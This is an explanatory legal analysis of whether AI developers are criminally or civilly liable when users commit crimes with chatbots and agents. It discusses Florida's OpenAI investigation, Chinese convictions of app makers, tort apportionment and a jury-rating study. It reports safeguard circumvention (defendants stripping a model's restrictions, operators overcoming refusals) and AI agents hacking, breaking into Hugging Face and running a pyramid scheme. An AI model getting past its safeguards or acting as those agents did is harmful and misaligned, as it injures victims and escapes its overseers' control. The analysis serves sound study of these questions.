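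In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico alleged that gun makers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to Mexican cartels, and designed some guns to appeal to cartel members. The Court again ruled unanimously for the companies. It found that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers helped with, that failing to police independent dealers was mere inaction, and that the designs also appealed to lawful buyers.

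A developer can rely on much of this reasoning, but the comparison with Twitter is imperfect. Twitter's systems passed along what other people had written, whereas a model composes an answer for each user and an agent carries out the next step of the crime, which looks far more like active help. The Court in *Taamneh* also left room for liability when a company supplies a routine service in an unusual way or sells something especially dangerous. The developer's best argument is therefore that nobody on its staff knew of this operator's crime or wanted it to succeed.

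Just Security draws practical signs of intent from two criminal cases. Prosecutors charged the managers of Backpage, a classified advertising website, with promoting prostitution. Staff had rewritten advertisements to hide what they were selling and coached advertisers in avoiding moderation. Two executives pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others. Prosecutors also charged the delivery company FedEx with helping illegal online pharmacies, alleging that it kept shipping their drugs after repeated official warnings. They dropped the case four days into the trial.

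Just Security compares FedEx and Backpage by how specific their help was, whether it mainly served criminals or everyone, and whether the company had shaped its business around the crime. A company that provides a general-purpose model to a burglar on the same terms as any other customer resembles FedEx, while one that removes a model's safeguards and advertises the result to fraudsters resembles Backpage.

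Wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court set two conditions: the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must deliberately avoid learning it. A manager who suspects that an account belongs to an extortionist and orders staff not to open its logs could meet both conditions, but a developer that merely monitors badly would not. Where the law requires a criminal purpose, prosecutors must still prove it, because wilful blindness substitutes only for knowledge.

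An AI company's employee can personally be an accomplice. A clear example is an engineer who takes a bribe to lift the restrictions on a criminal's account. It would be much harder to prosecute the reviewers who allegedly recognised the danger before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. They knew about a particular user, but OpenAI responded by closing the account, and so stopped helping that user. Failing to warn the police can make someone an accomplice only if they had a legal duty to act, and common-law countries generally impose no such duty on bystanders.

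The company's own guilt usually depends on somebody's state of mind. Just Security cites *New York Central v. United States* (1909), which made American companies criminally liable for offences that employees commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. English law has traditionally considered only the state of mind of a company's most senior people, though a 2023 Act extended this to senior managers for economic crimes. An American court has allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew, but courts have been reluctant to attribute to a company an intention that no single employee held.

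Krook prefers an Australian approach called systems intentionality, under which a court can infer a company's state of mind from its policies and practices. A developer that released agents without testing them could then be reckless as a company, even if every employee thought somebody else was responsible for testing.

### Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting. Section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes makes anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime a principal in the first degree if someone commits or attempts it. On that basis, Uthmeier argued that "if that bot were a person" it would face a murder charge, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*. He also acknowledged that his office was in "uncharted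 territory".

The comparison leaves out the mental state. A person who gave the same answers would be guilty only if they meant to help with a killing, because Florida's standard jury instruction requires "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done". A jury might doubt that someone who answered questions about victims, guns and crowds for two hours suspected nothing, but ChatGPT's answers do not show that anyone at OpenAI was following the conversation. Prosecutors also cannot hold the company liable by treating ChatGPT as a guilty employee, because the rule in *New York Central* requires a crime by a human employee.

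Prosecutors therefore need evidence about people. Besides OpenAI's policies, the Florida Attorney General's Office demanded organisation charts for three dates, including the day of the shooting, and a list of everyone working on ChatGPT with their roles. *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) compares this demand with a civil case in which a New Mexico jury found Meta liable after seeing evidence that the company had received repeated warnings about harm to children and kept the design choices that contributed to that harm. Ramsden and Loring think Florida is looking for a similar record at OpenAI.

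Ramsden and Loring write that criminal liability could follow if the developer intended to facilitate wrongdoing, knew that criminal use was likely, or consciously ignored clear risks. Only intent fits a charge of being a principal to premeditated murder. Evidence that executives ignored a known danger would suit a lesser charge such as manslaughter, for which Florida requires culpable negligence. For that charge, prosecutors would also have to prove that OpenAI's conduct caused the deaths. The gunman's decision to shoot would be a serious obstacle to proving causation, since it is the kind of free choice Kadish describes.

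OpenAI responded in part that ChatGPT is "a general-purpose tool" with hundreds of millions of lawful users, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. This is the FedEx argument, and it works better against an accusation of intent than one of recklessness.

Florida sued OpenAI in a separate civil case on 1 June, and the state Attorney General's Office said then that the criminal investigation was continuing. In late September, Attorney General Uthmeier asked the civil court to restrict OpenAI's development work (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). No criminal charges against OpenAI or its staff appear to be public as of early December 2026.

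Uthmeier has meanwhile asked for a law that would make companies criminally liable when an AI product they own, control or distribute takes part in a crime, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. It would reach companies with "practical control" over a product's design, training, deployment or safety settings. Penalties could include fines, restitution and court-ordered monitoring. The attorney general's office had not released the full text when The Capitolist published *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), so it is unclear whether prosecutors would have to prove intent. Uthmeier's questions about executives suggest that intent would still matter. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) quotes him asking, "What intentionality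 was there? How aware were they" of the crimes?

### The Shanghai prosecution

Chinese courts have already jailed people for what a chatbot wrote. Two people behind Alien Chat, a companion app whose users held sexual conversations with AI characters, appealed to the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court. On 3 December 2026 the court found them guilty of producing and disseminating obscene material for profit and upheld their sentences of four years and eighteen months, according to the Beijing News report *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* (刘, 2026).

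The defendants connected their app to a foreign model, which they had not trained, and overcame its restrictions so that it would keep producing obscene text. The trial court relied on this in September 2025 when it convicted them of producing obscene material. *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), from 扬子晚报 (Yangtze Evening Post), gives the court's figures. The app had about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 had paid a total of more than 3.6 million yuan. Examiners sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 of them, or 29 percent, as obscene. The obscene chats involved 141 of the 150 users.

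The authorities disagreed about the offence. The police detained one defendant for producing obscene material, prosecutors eventually charged the defendant with disseminating it, the trial court convicted for producing it, and the appeal court found that both offences applied. The disagreement is partly about who made the text: the user who typed the request, the model that wrote the reply, or the people who set the model up to write it.

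A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, answered that question in a similar case about an image generator. *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (法治日报 [Legal Daily], 2026) reports that the defendants blamed the users, who had picked the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output and directly caused it by their conduct. It sentenced six people to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

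Both courts treated the app makers as principals, so neither had to find a user guilty and the difficulties of accomplice law never arose. The Yuyao court's reasoning about control would be dangerous for developers if courts extended it to every output, because a developer always builds the framework in which its users act. But the defendants in both cases had deliberately set up a model to produce illegal material and charged for it. By Just Security's three signs, they resemble Backpage much more than OpenAI in the Florida case. The defendants' conduct therefore explains the contrast between Shanghai and Florida at least as much as the differences between the two legal systems do, although American law would treat most sexual text between an adult and a chatbot as lawful.

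Sentencing by a raw count of the model's outputs would also exaggerate the seriousness of the crime. The Yuyao operation generated more than 370,000 still images but earned only about $24,000. Zhu Zhanglin, a judge in the case, said that courts should discount quantities that are high merely because a model produces images at the press of a button.

### Proposals for crimes that nobody intended

In Krook's pyramid scheme example, a model commits what would be a crime but no person had the required intent, which may be a gap in the law. Krook works through five scenarios with four parties in each (the user, the AI agent, the developer and any hired workers) and finds clear liability in only one of the 20 outcomes. Ten depend on what the party knew or intended, and nine involve no liability.

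These numbers make the gap look bigger than it is. Five of the nine outcomes without liability concern the AI agent, which can never be liable under present law. There is also no gap when the developer is innocent but the user is guilty of the same crime. The gap consists only of cases in which every person involved is innocent, and Krook's count does not measure how common those are.

Existing offences cover some of the ground between intention and innocence:

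| Offence | What the defendant must have thought |
|---|---|
| Accomplice, Model Penal Code | Had the purpose of promoting or facilitating the crime |
| Accomplice, England | Intended to help or encourage, knowing the essential facts |
| Assisting an offence, England (Serious Crime Act 2007, section 45) | Believed that the crime would happen and that the act would help |
| Criminal facilitation, New York | Believed it probable that they were helping someone who intended a crime |
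| Reckless homicide | Consciously disregarded a serious risk of death |
| Strict liability offence | Nothing in particular |

The English offence of assisting applies even if the crime never takes place. It could cover a developer's employee who believed that a particular user was about to commit fraud and kept the account running for the revenue, even if prosecutors could not prove that the employee wanted the fraud to succeed. It would not cover someone who knew only that some of the developer's millions of users were fraudsters.

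Recklessness is the most natural basis for extending liability to developers, and prosecutors have tried it with other products. Just Security describes an Indiana case in which prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto fire, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver instead. Marjorie Knoller was convicted of murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. There had been about 30 earlier incidents, and she had ignored repeated warnings. A jury would probably convict a developer only if the developer had ignored warnings nearly as specific.

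Krook would go further and make developers strictly liable for systemic harm to society, so that prosecutors would not have to prove fault. The proposal is modelled on pollution law, under which a factory owner can be guilty of poisoning a river without having meant to. Strict liability would give developers a reason to prevent harm that they would otherwise call unforeseeable. Krook also proposes making users strictly liable for commonly known risks, and creating a new offence of knowingly overcoming a model's safeguards.

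Strict liability seems unjust because a conviction condemns defendants as well as penalizing them, even if they took every reasonable precaution. It may not deter much either. Krook concedes that people still overcome safeguards after many years of research, so even a careful developer could expect to offend sooner or later. A rule that developers will break whether or not they are careful gives them little reason to be careful. Large fines would also hurt the biggest companies less than small ones or volunteers who publish open models.

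The proposed offence of overcoming safeguards has a different weakness. In the freight company case, it would add only a minor charge against someone already guilty of hacking and extortion. It would matter mainly for people who had not yet harmed anyone, many of whom are researchers looking for flaws. Krook acknowledges this objection. Requiring proof that the user intended a further crime would protect the researchers, but the offence would then not cover any user who never intended one.

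Some legal scholars would punish the AI system. Krook rejects this because a user can open a new session after one instance is punished, while shutting down a whole model would affect every other user. A more promising variant ties a person's AI agents to a registered entity that can hold money and pay fines. That entity would resemble a company, and the person who funded it would ultimately pay its fines.

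Perhaps some of these cases should not be crimes at all. When a dam fails despite careful design and maintenance, the victims need compensation, but that does not mean someone must go to prison. If a user gave a lawful instruction and the developer had tested the agent properly, a pyramid scheme that the agent set up may be closer to an accident than to a fraud. This argument weakens once such accidents become familiar, because a user who knows that agents sometimes break the law to meet a goal, and still lets one act on its own with a bank account, is risking other people's money. Ordinary recklessness offences could cover that user without any new theory of what the model is.

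## Deciding the developer's share in a civil claim

A victim who sues a developer must show that the developer breached a duty to them, for example through carelessness, or supplied a defective product, and that this caused the harm. The victim does not have to prove that anyone at the company wanted a crime to happen. The court can divide the loss by percentage, but it must also decide whether the operator's crime breaks the legal link between the developer's conduct and the harm.

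The warehouse burglary illustrates these steps. Suppose the burglar tells the chatbot about the guards' shifts, and on Monday the chatbot recommends Thursday, when only one guard is on duty. The developer's automated system flags the conversation as a planned burglary, but nobody reads it. On Thursday the burglar breaks in and badly injures the guard with the crowbar. The guard sues both the burglar, who has no money, and the developer.

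Many real claimants are at an early stage of the same process. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reported in early September that 30 new suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting had followed seven from April. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI in a California federal court. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) describes a suit by Reese Gourley, who survived the Florida State University shooting. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in that shooting, has brought a separate suit.

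*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. The states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety. A state can often prove that a company misled consumers without proving that any conversation led to a crime, but a victim seeking compensation for an injury must prove what caused it. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided after a trial whether a chatbot's answers caused a user's crime.

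### Duty

American law generally requires people to take reasonable care not to create a risk of physical injury to others, but it does not generally require them to protect strangers from a third party. The main exception is for special relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person may have to take steps to protect that person.

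OpenAI denies that it has a duty like a therapist's. In its motion to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, it argues that no law required it to report the shooter's conversations to the police, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Law360 reports a similar motion in one of the Florida cases, where OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

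These arguments work best against a claim that OpenAI failed to rescue people from a danger it had no part in. If the chatbot's own answers made the danger worse, a claimant can rely on the ordinary duty of care instead. The guard could rely on that duty because of the Thursday recommendation. If the chatbot had refused every question and the developer had only ignored the flag, the guard would need to show a special relationship.

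The Tumbler Ridge claimants make both kinds of allegation. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) cites reports in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the shooter had made and later advised her on improving it. If the reports are accurate, ChatGPT gave her tailored advice, which would help the claimants argue that OpenAI did more than fail to intervene. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the chat logs, but not the conversations about weapons and explosives. She called ChatGPT's responses a central issue in the cases.

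The argument that OpenAI could not have known about a plan is hard to assess because the gunman's messages reached its computers, even if no employee read them. A court could decide that a company knows only what its staff know. It could also ask what the company would have learned from a reasonable monitoring system, which is closer to how negligence law usually treats dangers that someone should have noticed.

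The developer's liability also depends on the type of loss. In the original hacking case, the freight company lost money and control of its records, but nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover purely financial losses from a gas company whose leak had driven their customers away. The freight company's negligence claim could fail for the same reason, even if the model carried out nearly all of the attack. A contract with the developer might give the company another claim, but most victims of hacking have no contract with the developer of the attacker's model.

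### Breach and defect

To decide whether a developer was careless, a court compares its conduct with what a reasonable developer would have done. One well-known test comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. The invented figures used earlier for a chatbot's flagged users put the chance that a flagged person was planning an attack at about 0.9 percent. Suppose each attack would cause $10 million of harm, and that having an employee read the flagged conversation would prevent one attack in 100. Reading it is then worth about $890 on average, far more than it is likely to cost. Calling the police about every flagged user is harder to justify, because more than 99 percent of them are harmless and a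 police visit could do them serious damage.

Internal records can show what a company's own specialists thought was reasonable. The Tumbler Ridge claimants rely on the alleged internal recommendation to alert the police. OpenAI replies, according to IT之家, that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times, and that the claimants have quoted selectively. The refusals are evidence of care in the chatbot's design. But they also suggest that OpenAI had plenty of warning, which could weaken its defence against the claim that it should have alerted the police.

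Claimants also sue under product liability law because it can make a company strictly liable for a defective product, without proof of carelessness. It is uncertain whether a chatbot counts as a product. Ayanian notes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically treated software as a service.

The most important ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which concerned a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with a companion chatbot. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) explains that Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She also allowed a claim that Google had supplied a defective component, which should concern any developer whose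 model runs inside another company's app. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed the ruling.

Judge Conway's distinction is difficult to apply to criminal advice. The sentence that recommended Thursday is an expression, so the guard would have to argue that the defect was the lack of any mechanism to stop such a sentence or alert a person to it. Joshi makes this kind of argument in the complaint, alleging that ChatGPT should have alerted a human to the gunman's conversations.

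A failure-to-warn claim seems weaker when the harm is a crime. In *Garcia*, the mother alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers, and the court accepted this as enough at that stage. A warning that chatbots can help with burglary would hardly have stopped the burglar, and the guard had no reason to read one.

Developers also have defences largely unrelated to causation. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what other people write. Joshi anticipates this defence in her complaint, arguing that OpenAI is itself responsible for creating ChatGPT's replies. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she also disputes OpenAI's reliance on the First Amendment. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not protect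 the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book, and OpenAI has made no such concession.

### Factual cause

Investigators often ask whether a crime would have happened without the model. In a negligence claim, the court asks whether the harm would have happened if the developer had behaved properly. A model that behaves properly is still available to the operator, so the answer depends on what the developer should have done differently:

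- If the chatbot should have refused to recommend a night, the guard must show that the burglar would probably not have chosen Thursday anyway.
- If the developer should have closed the account after Monday's flag, the claim probably fails, because the burglar already had the advice.
- If the developer should have called the police, the guard must show that the police would probably have stopped the burglar or warned the freight company in time.

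If the complaint is about the advice, it helps the developer that the burglar could have got similar advice from a rival chatbot. This is no defence to the complaint about the police, because switching chatbots would not have protected the burglar from a police visit.

This affects how a court should treat some of OpenAI's evidence in the Tumbler Ridge cases. The claimants allege that an update in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to get. According to IT之家, OpenAI replies that the shooter complained about the new version after a series of safety responses, said she would use a different AI tool, and then used ChatGPT over 90 percent less. If the logs confirm this, it is good evidence against that allegation, but it has little bearing on whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting.

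California uses a "substantial factor" test for cause in negligence cases, which Ayanian traces to *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). Under the state's standard jury instructions, even conduct that made up a large share of the work is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, except where several causes were each enough to produce the harm.

### The operator's crime as an intervening act

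Even if the developer's failure was a factual cause, the developer can argue that the burglar's free choice to attack the guard was an intervening act. Courts once accepted this argument readily when the later act was a deliberate crime. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, rejects it where the defendant's conduct was negligent because such a crime was likely. If a security company carelessly leaves a gate unlocked and a thief walks through, the company can't escape liability by blaming the thief, since keeping thieves out was the reason to lock the gate.

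The guard can use the same reasoning. The conversation was dangerous because it described a plan to burgle a guarded building, and violence against a guard is an obvious risk of such a burglary. The argument would be much weaker if the burglar had only asked when the street was quiet. That question doesn't suggest a crime, so the risk of one could hardly have made the answer careless.

Two Colorado cases about mass shootings show how much warnings can matter. After the 2012 Aurora cinema shooting, a federal judge dismissed the victims' claims against the cinema chain. He found that the gunman's planned attack was so clearly the predominant cause that no reasonable jury could treat the chain's security lapses as a substantial factor. In *Rocky Mountain Planned Parenthood v. Wagner* (2020), the Colorado Supreme Court let victims of a clinic shooting take their claim against the clinic's operator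 to a jury. The operator had known about threats and earlier violence against abortion providers.

Tumbler Ridge looks more like the clinic case because OpenAI had reviewed and banned the shooter's account months before the attack. The Florida case is harder to classify because ChatGPT answered the gunman's questions shortly before the attack, but no public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI had noticed him.

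The AI LEAD Act, a bill that senators introduced in 2025, could change parts of this analysis. Under the bill, a developer could be liable for a product that was unreasonably dangerous when "used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner" (quoted in Rinkerman). The claimant would still have to prove that the defect was a proximate cause of the harm, so courts would have to decide when a crime breaks the causal chain.

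### Dividing the damages

Suppose the guard succeeds at every step. The jury awards $10 million and finds the burglar 80 percent responsible and the developer 20 percent.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000) lists two kinds of factors for setting such percentages. The first is the nature of each party's risky conduct, including whether they knew of the risk, were indifferent to it, or intended the harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. The burglar's intent explains most of the 80 percent. A jury could raise the developer's share if employees had read the flag and ignored it, even though the chatbot's contribution to the burglary would be the same.

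The percentages therefore measure responsibility, not causal contribution. The *Restatement*'s commentary uses the word "responsibility" because assigning shares of "causation" wrongly suggests that a single injury can be divided by cause. An expert's count of how much of the planning and execution the model did can help a jury judge the causal connection, but the jury shouldn't adopt that count as the developer's share.

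How much the developer pays depends on both the state's rule and the percentages. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the developer owes $2 million. The guard never collects the other $8 million because the burglar has no money. Under joint and several liability, the guard can collect the whole award from either defendant. The developer owes $10 million and can try to recover $8 million from the burglar.

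California combines these rules. Liability is joint for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, and generally several for non-economic losses, such as pain. If the guard's award consists of $4 million in economic losses and $6 million in non-economic losses, the developer owes

$4 million + (20% × $6 million) = $5.2 million

California juries can assign part of the responsibility to a deliberate attacker. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a jury assigned 75 percent to a man who attacked a customer outside a bar, 20 percent to the bar and 5 percent to the customer. The appeal court limited the bar's liability for non-economic losses to its 20 percent share.

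Under this approach, a careless defendant oddly pays less when the crime it should have prevented is worse, because the criminal's share is larger. The *Restatement* therefore makes defendants who failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong jointly liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as their own. Under that rule, the developer would owe the full $10 million. The developer would reply that it sells a general-purpose chatbot and had no duty to guard against this specific risk, but that argument is weaker when its own system had flagged this burglary.

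The Florida Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997). An unknown attacker had shot McDonald in a shop's car park, and McDonald sued the businesses responsible for security. The court refused to let the jury assign a percentage of fault to the attacker. The state's apportionment statute did not cover actions based on an intentional tort, and the court thought it irrational to reduce the businesses' liability because of the crime that security should have prevented. Under this rule, the developer in the guard's case would be the only party left in the split and would owe $10 million.

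| Rule | Developer owes the guard |
|---|---|
| Several liability | $2 million |
| California's combined rule | $5.2 million |
| Joint and several liability | $10 million |
| Burglar left out of the split | $10 million |

The last two rules give different results if another party was also careless. Suppose the jury would assign 80 percent to the burglar, 15 percent to the developer and 5 percent to a company that failed to repair the warehouse alarm. Under joint and several liability, the guard could collect the full $10 million from either company. If the court instead applies several liability but leaves the burglar out, and the jury keeps the same ratio between the two companies, the developer owes $7.5 million and the other company $2.5 million.

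Florida's legislature changed the rule for property owners in 2023. When someone injured by a criminal on commercial property sues the owner, the jury must now consider the criminal's fault too. The statute does not mention AI developers, so claimants against OpenAI can argue that *Merrill Crossings* still applies to their negligence claims. The owner of a badly lit car park might then pay much less than the developer for the same shooting, although nothing in the reasoning of *Merrill Crossings* justifies the difference.

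### When there is no criminal operator

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI was evaluating the agents that broke in, so it was both their developer and their operator.

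Without a criminal operator, no human crime can break the chain of causation, and nobody else can take 80 percent of the responsibility. OpenAI might argue that Hugging Face's security was poor, but the main dispute is likely to be over what OpenAI should have foreseen and how it should have contained the agents. Iowa's lawsuit includes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

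AB 316, a California statute in force since January 2026, prevents a developer in this position from blaming the agents. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm", but can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

A claimant relying on AB 316 still has to prove every step of the claim, because the statute does not itself make anyone liable. OpenAI cannot argue that it escapes liability because the agents acted on their own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what they did. Courts will have to distinguish the two arguments, even though much of the evidence for them would be the same. The statute refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so it is unclear how it applies when the state sues over an attack on a private company.

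In the guard's case, AB 316 would stop the developer from arguing that the chatbot chose Thursday by itself, but the developer could still blame the burglar. The statute also covers users, so an operator whose agent stole from someone could not defend against the victim's civil claim by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

### The European Union's directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive resolves some of these questions in the claimant's favour. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but it covers only products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Most models in use at the start of that month therefore remain under the 1985 directive unless a later update changes them substantially.

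Under the new directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product was defective.

The claimant still has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but a court presumes the link if the product was defective and the harm is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. It can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity. The developer can rebut either presumption.

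These rules would help the guard prove facts about the chatbot more than facts about the burglar. Disclosure could show why the chatbot recommended Thursday and what happened to the flag. Neither presumption would establish what the burglar would have done if the chatbot had refused, although a court might accept that a burglary is a typical result of a defect that lets a chatbot help plan one.

If a defect contributed to the harm, a third party's contribution does not reduce the developer's liability. The 1985 directive has the same rule. The developer would owe the guard all of a €10 million award even if a national court considered the burglar 80 percent responsible, but could then try to recover money from the burglar.

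Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the freight company could not use it to recover its losses. The directive's introductory text also says that information is not a product. In the *Krone* case (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A developer will compare its chatbot's answers to that advice. The claimant's best reply is that the defect was in the software that produced and failed to check the answers, which is close to the argument in *Garcia*.

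### How jurors might set the percentages

In the United States, juries often set the percentages, and the factors they must weigh leave plenty of room for intuition. The five experiments by Carro and Lagnado give some evidence of these intuitions. Participants rated each party to an invented bank hack on a separate scale from 0 to 100. The first experiment had 50 participants, and the others had about 160 each.

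| Experiment | Story | Average causality ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | User asks for money; AI chooses hacking | User 42, AI 80 |
| 2 | User orders the hacking | User 82, AI 62 |
| 2 | User asks for money; AI chooses hacking | User 51, AI 80 |
| 2 | AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | User 48, AI 78 |
| 3 | AI orders a human to hack | AI 56, human 84 |
| 3 | AI asks a human for money; human chooses hacking | AI 27, human 93 |
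| 4 | User orders the hacking; developer ignored test results | User 86, AI 54, developer 78 |
| 4 | AI chooses hacking; developer tested too little | User 38, AI 73, developer 82 |
| 5 | User orders the hacking; AI has two parts | User 89, language model 52, agentic tool 57 |
| 5 | AI chooses hacking; AI has two parts | User 25, language model 69, agentic tool 78 |

Participants rated the human as a greater cause than the AI system, whether the human ordered the hacking or carried it out on the AI system's orders. They seem to have held humans to a higher standard than AI systems for the same conduct. Carro and Lagnado think this may be because people see an AI system as less free to refuse an order.

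Adding a developer lowered the user's average rating from 51 to 38 when the AI system chose hacking, but did not significantly change it when the user had ordered the hacking. The AI system's rating did not change significantly in either case. The operator chose the crime in most of the crimes discussed here, so these results give little reason to fear that jurors would excuse the operator because a large company is also in court.

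Describing the AI system as two parts had a larger effect. When the system chose hacking, the user's average fell from 51 to 25 if the story split it into a language model that planned and a tool that acted, even though the user did the same thing in both versions. A lawyer for a user whose agent committed an unexpected crime might therefore benefit from naming as many components as possible.

The causality ratings also departed from the but-for test. In the fourth experiment, when the user ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses would still have been fairly likely without the user (59 on a scale from 0 to 100), but much less likely without the AI system (24) or the developer (29). Yet they gave the user the highest causality rating. Jurors who think this way might assign the largest percentage to a person they consider replaceable. The law allows this if that person intended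 the harm.

For a rough idea of how much money could depend on such judgements, suppose a jury divided responsibility between the user and the developer in proportion to the ratings each received in the fourth experiment, leaving out the AI system because it cannot pay damages. The developer's share would be 78/(86 + 78), or about 48 percent, if the user ordered the hacking, and 82/(38 + 82), or about 68 percent, if the AI system chose it. On a $10 million award under several liability, the developer would owe about $4.8 million in the first case and $6.8 million in the second. Some of that difference is reasonable, because the user in the second case had not asked for a crime.

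Real juries may not divide responsibility this way. The participants rated causes separately, without legal instructions or disputed testimony, and did not have to agree on a verdict. All five experiments concerned theft from a bank, and people may react differently to a shooting. Different groups of participants rated the stories with and without a developer, and the fall from 51 to 38 only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). In the story where the AI system chose hacking, the version with a developer also added that the user had left the system unsupervised, so the developer was not the only difference.

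A court could still take sensible precautions:

- The judge can ask the jury to decide breach and factual cause before it discusses percentages, so that a strong feeling about the developer does not replace proof.
- The verdict form can list only people and companies that the law allows to bear a share. The model and its components should not appear on it.
- The instructions can explain that the percentages measure responsibility, and that a party's share of the commands or working hours does not settle them.
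- The judge can limit expert testimony about a single figure, such as "90 percent of the work", unless the expert explains what it counts and leaves out.
- Where state law allows, the judge can tell jurors how the percentages affect payment, because they may not realise that a small share could leave the victim with most of the loss.

Carro and Lagnado did not test instructions or verdict forms. Researchers could do so by giving mock juries the same evidence with different forms and comparing the percentages they agree on.

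## Choosing safeguards from the findings

After a crime, developers and regulators can use the same findings as courts to decide what to change before the next one. If a model made a large difference to the crime, withholding its help could prevent similar crimes. If the model carried out most of the crime while running on the developer's servers, the developer had many chances to notice it.

The table combines the two findings, with a typical case and a suitable response in each cell.

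| | Model made a large difference | Model made little difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Model did most of the execution** | An unskilled operator with no other tool sets an agent on a company. Restrict the capability to verified users and limit unattended operation. | An experienced gang automates work it could already do, as in the British school attack. Monitor accounts, ban offenders and warn victims. |
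| **Model did little of the execution** | A stuck operator gets one answer that is available nowhere else. Refuse that request or remove the capability. | A burglar asks when a street is quiet. Keep answering such questions, but look for signs of a plan and call the police if people are in danger. |

The freight company theft belongs in the top left cell if the operator's laptop has no other tool, and in the top right if it has the old scanning program. If the operator had that program, a firmer refusal would only have delayed the theft, but the developer could still have noticed 300 commands in one night.

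The boundary between high and low is a judgement, and a case can move from the left column to the right when a rival releases an equally capable model. A single crime is also weak grounds for changing a service that millions of people use. A developer needs evidence of how common such cases are, and uplift trials can help show how much difference the model makes across many users.

### Refusals and removed capabilities

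A refusal withholds advice or stops the model from carrying out a step. It is most useful in the bottom-left cell, where the crime depends on a single answer.

Biasini reports that most of the operators in the prompt logs Talos collected overcame refusals, on every model and platform in the collection. This suggests that refusals often fail against people who persist. The logs can't be used to estimate how many others refusals deter, because someone who gave up after a refusal would have left little for Talos to find.

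Cisco Talos argues that refusals can also obstruct investigators who need a model to analyse malicious material. It wants organisations to be able to lift particular safeguards temporarily, when authorised, using controls in their own agent software. That would help a company under attack, but an intruder who had taken over the company's software might also get access to the model with those safeguards lifted.

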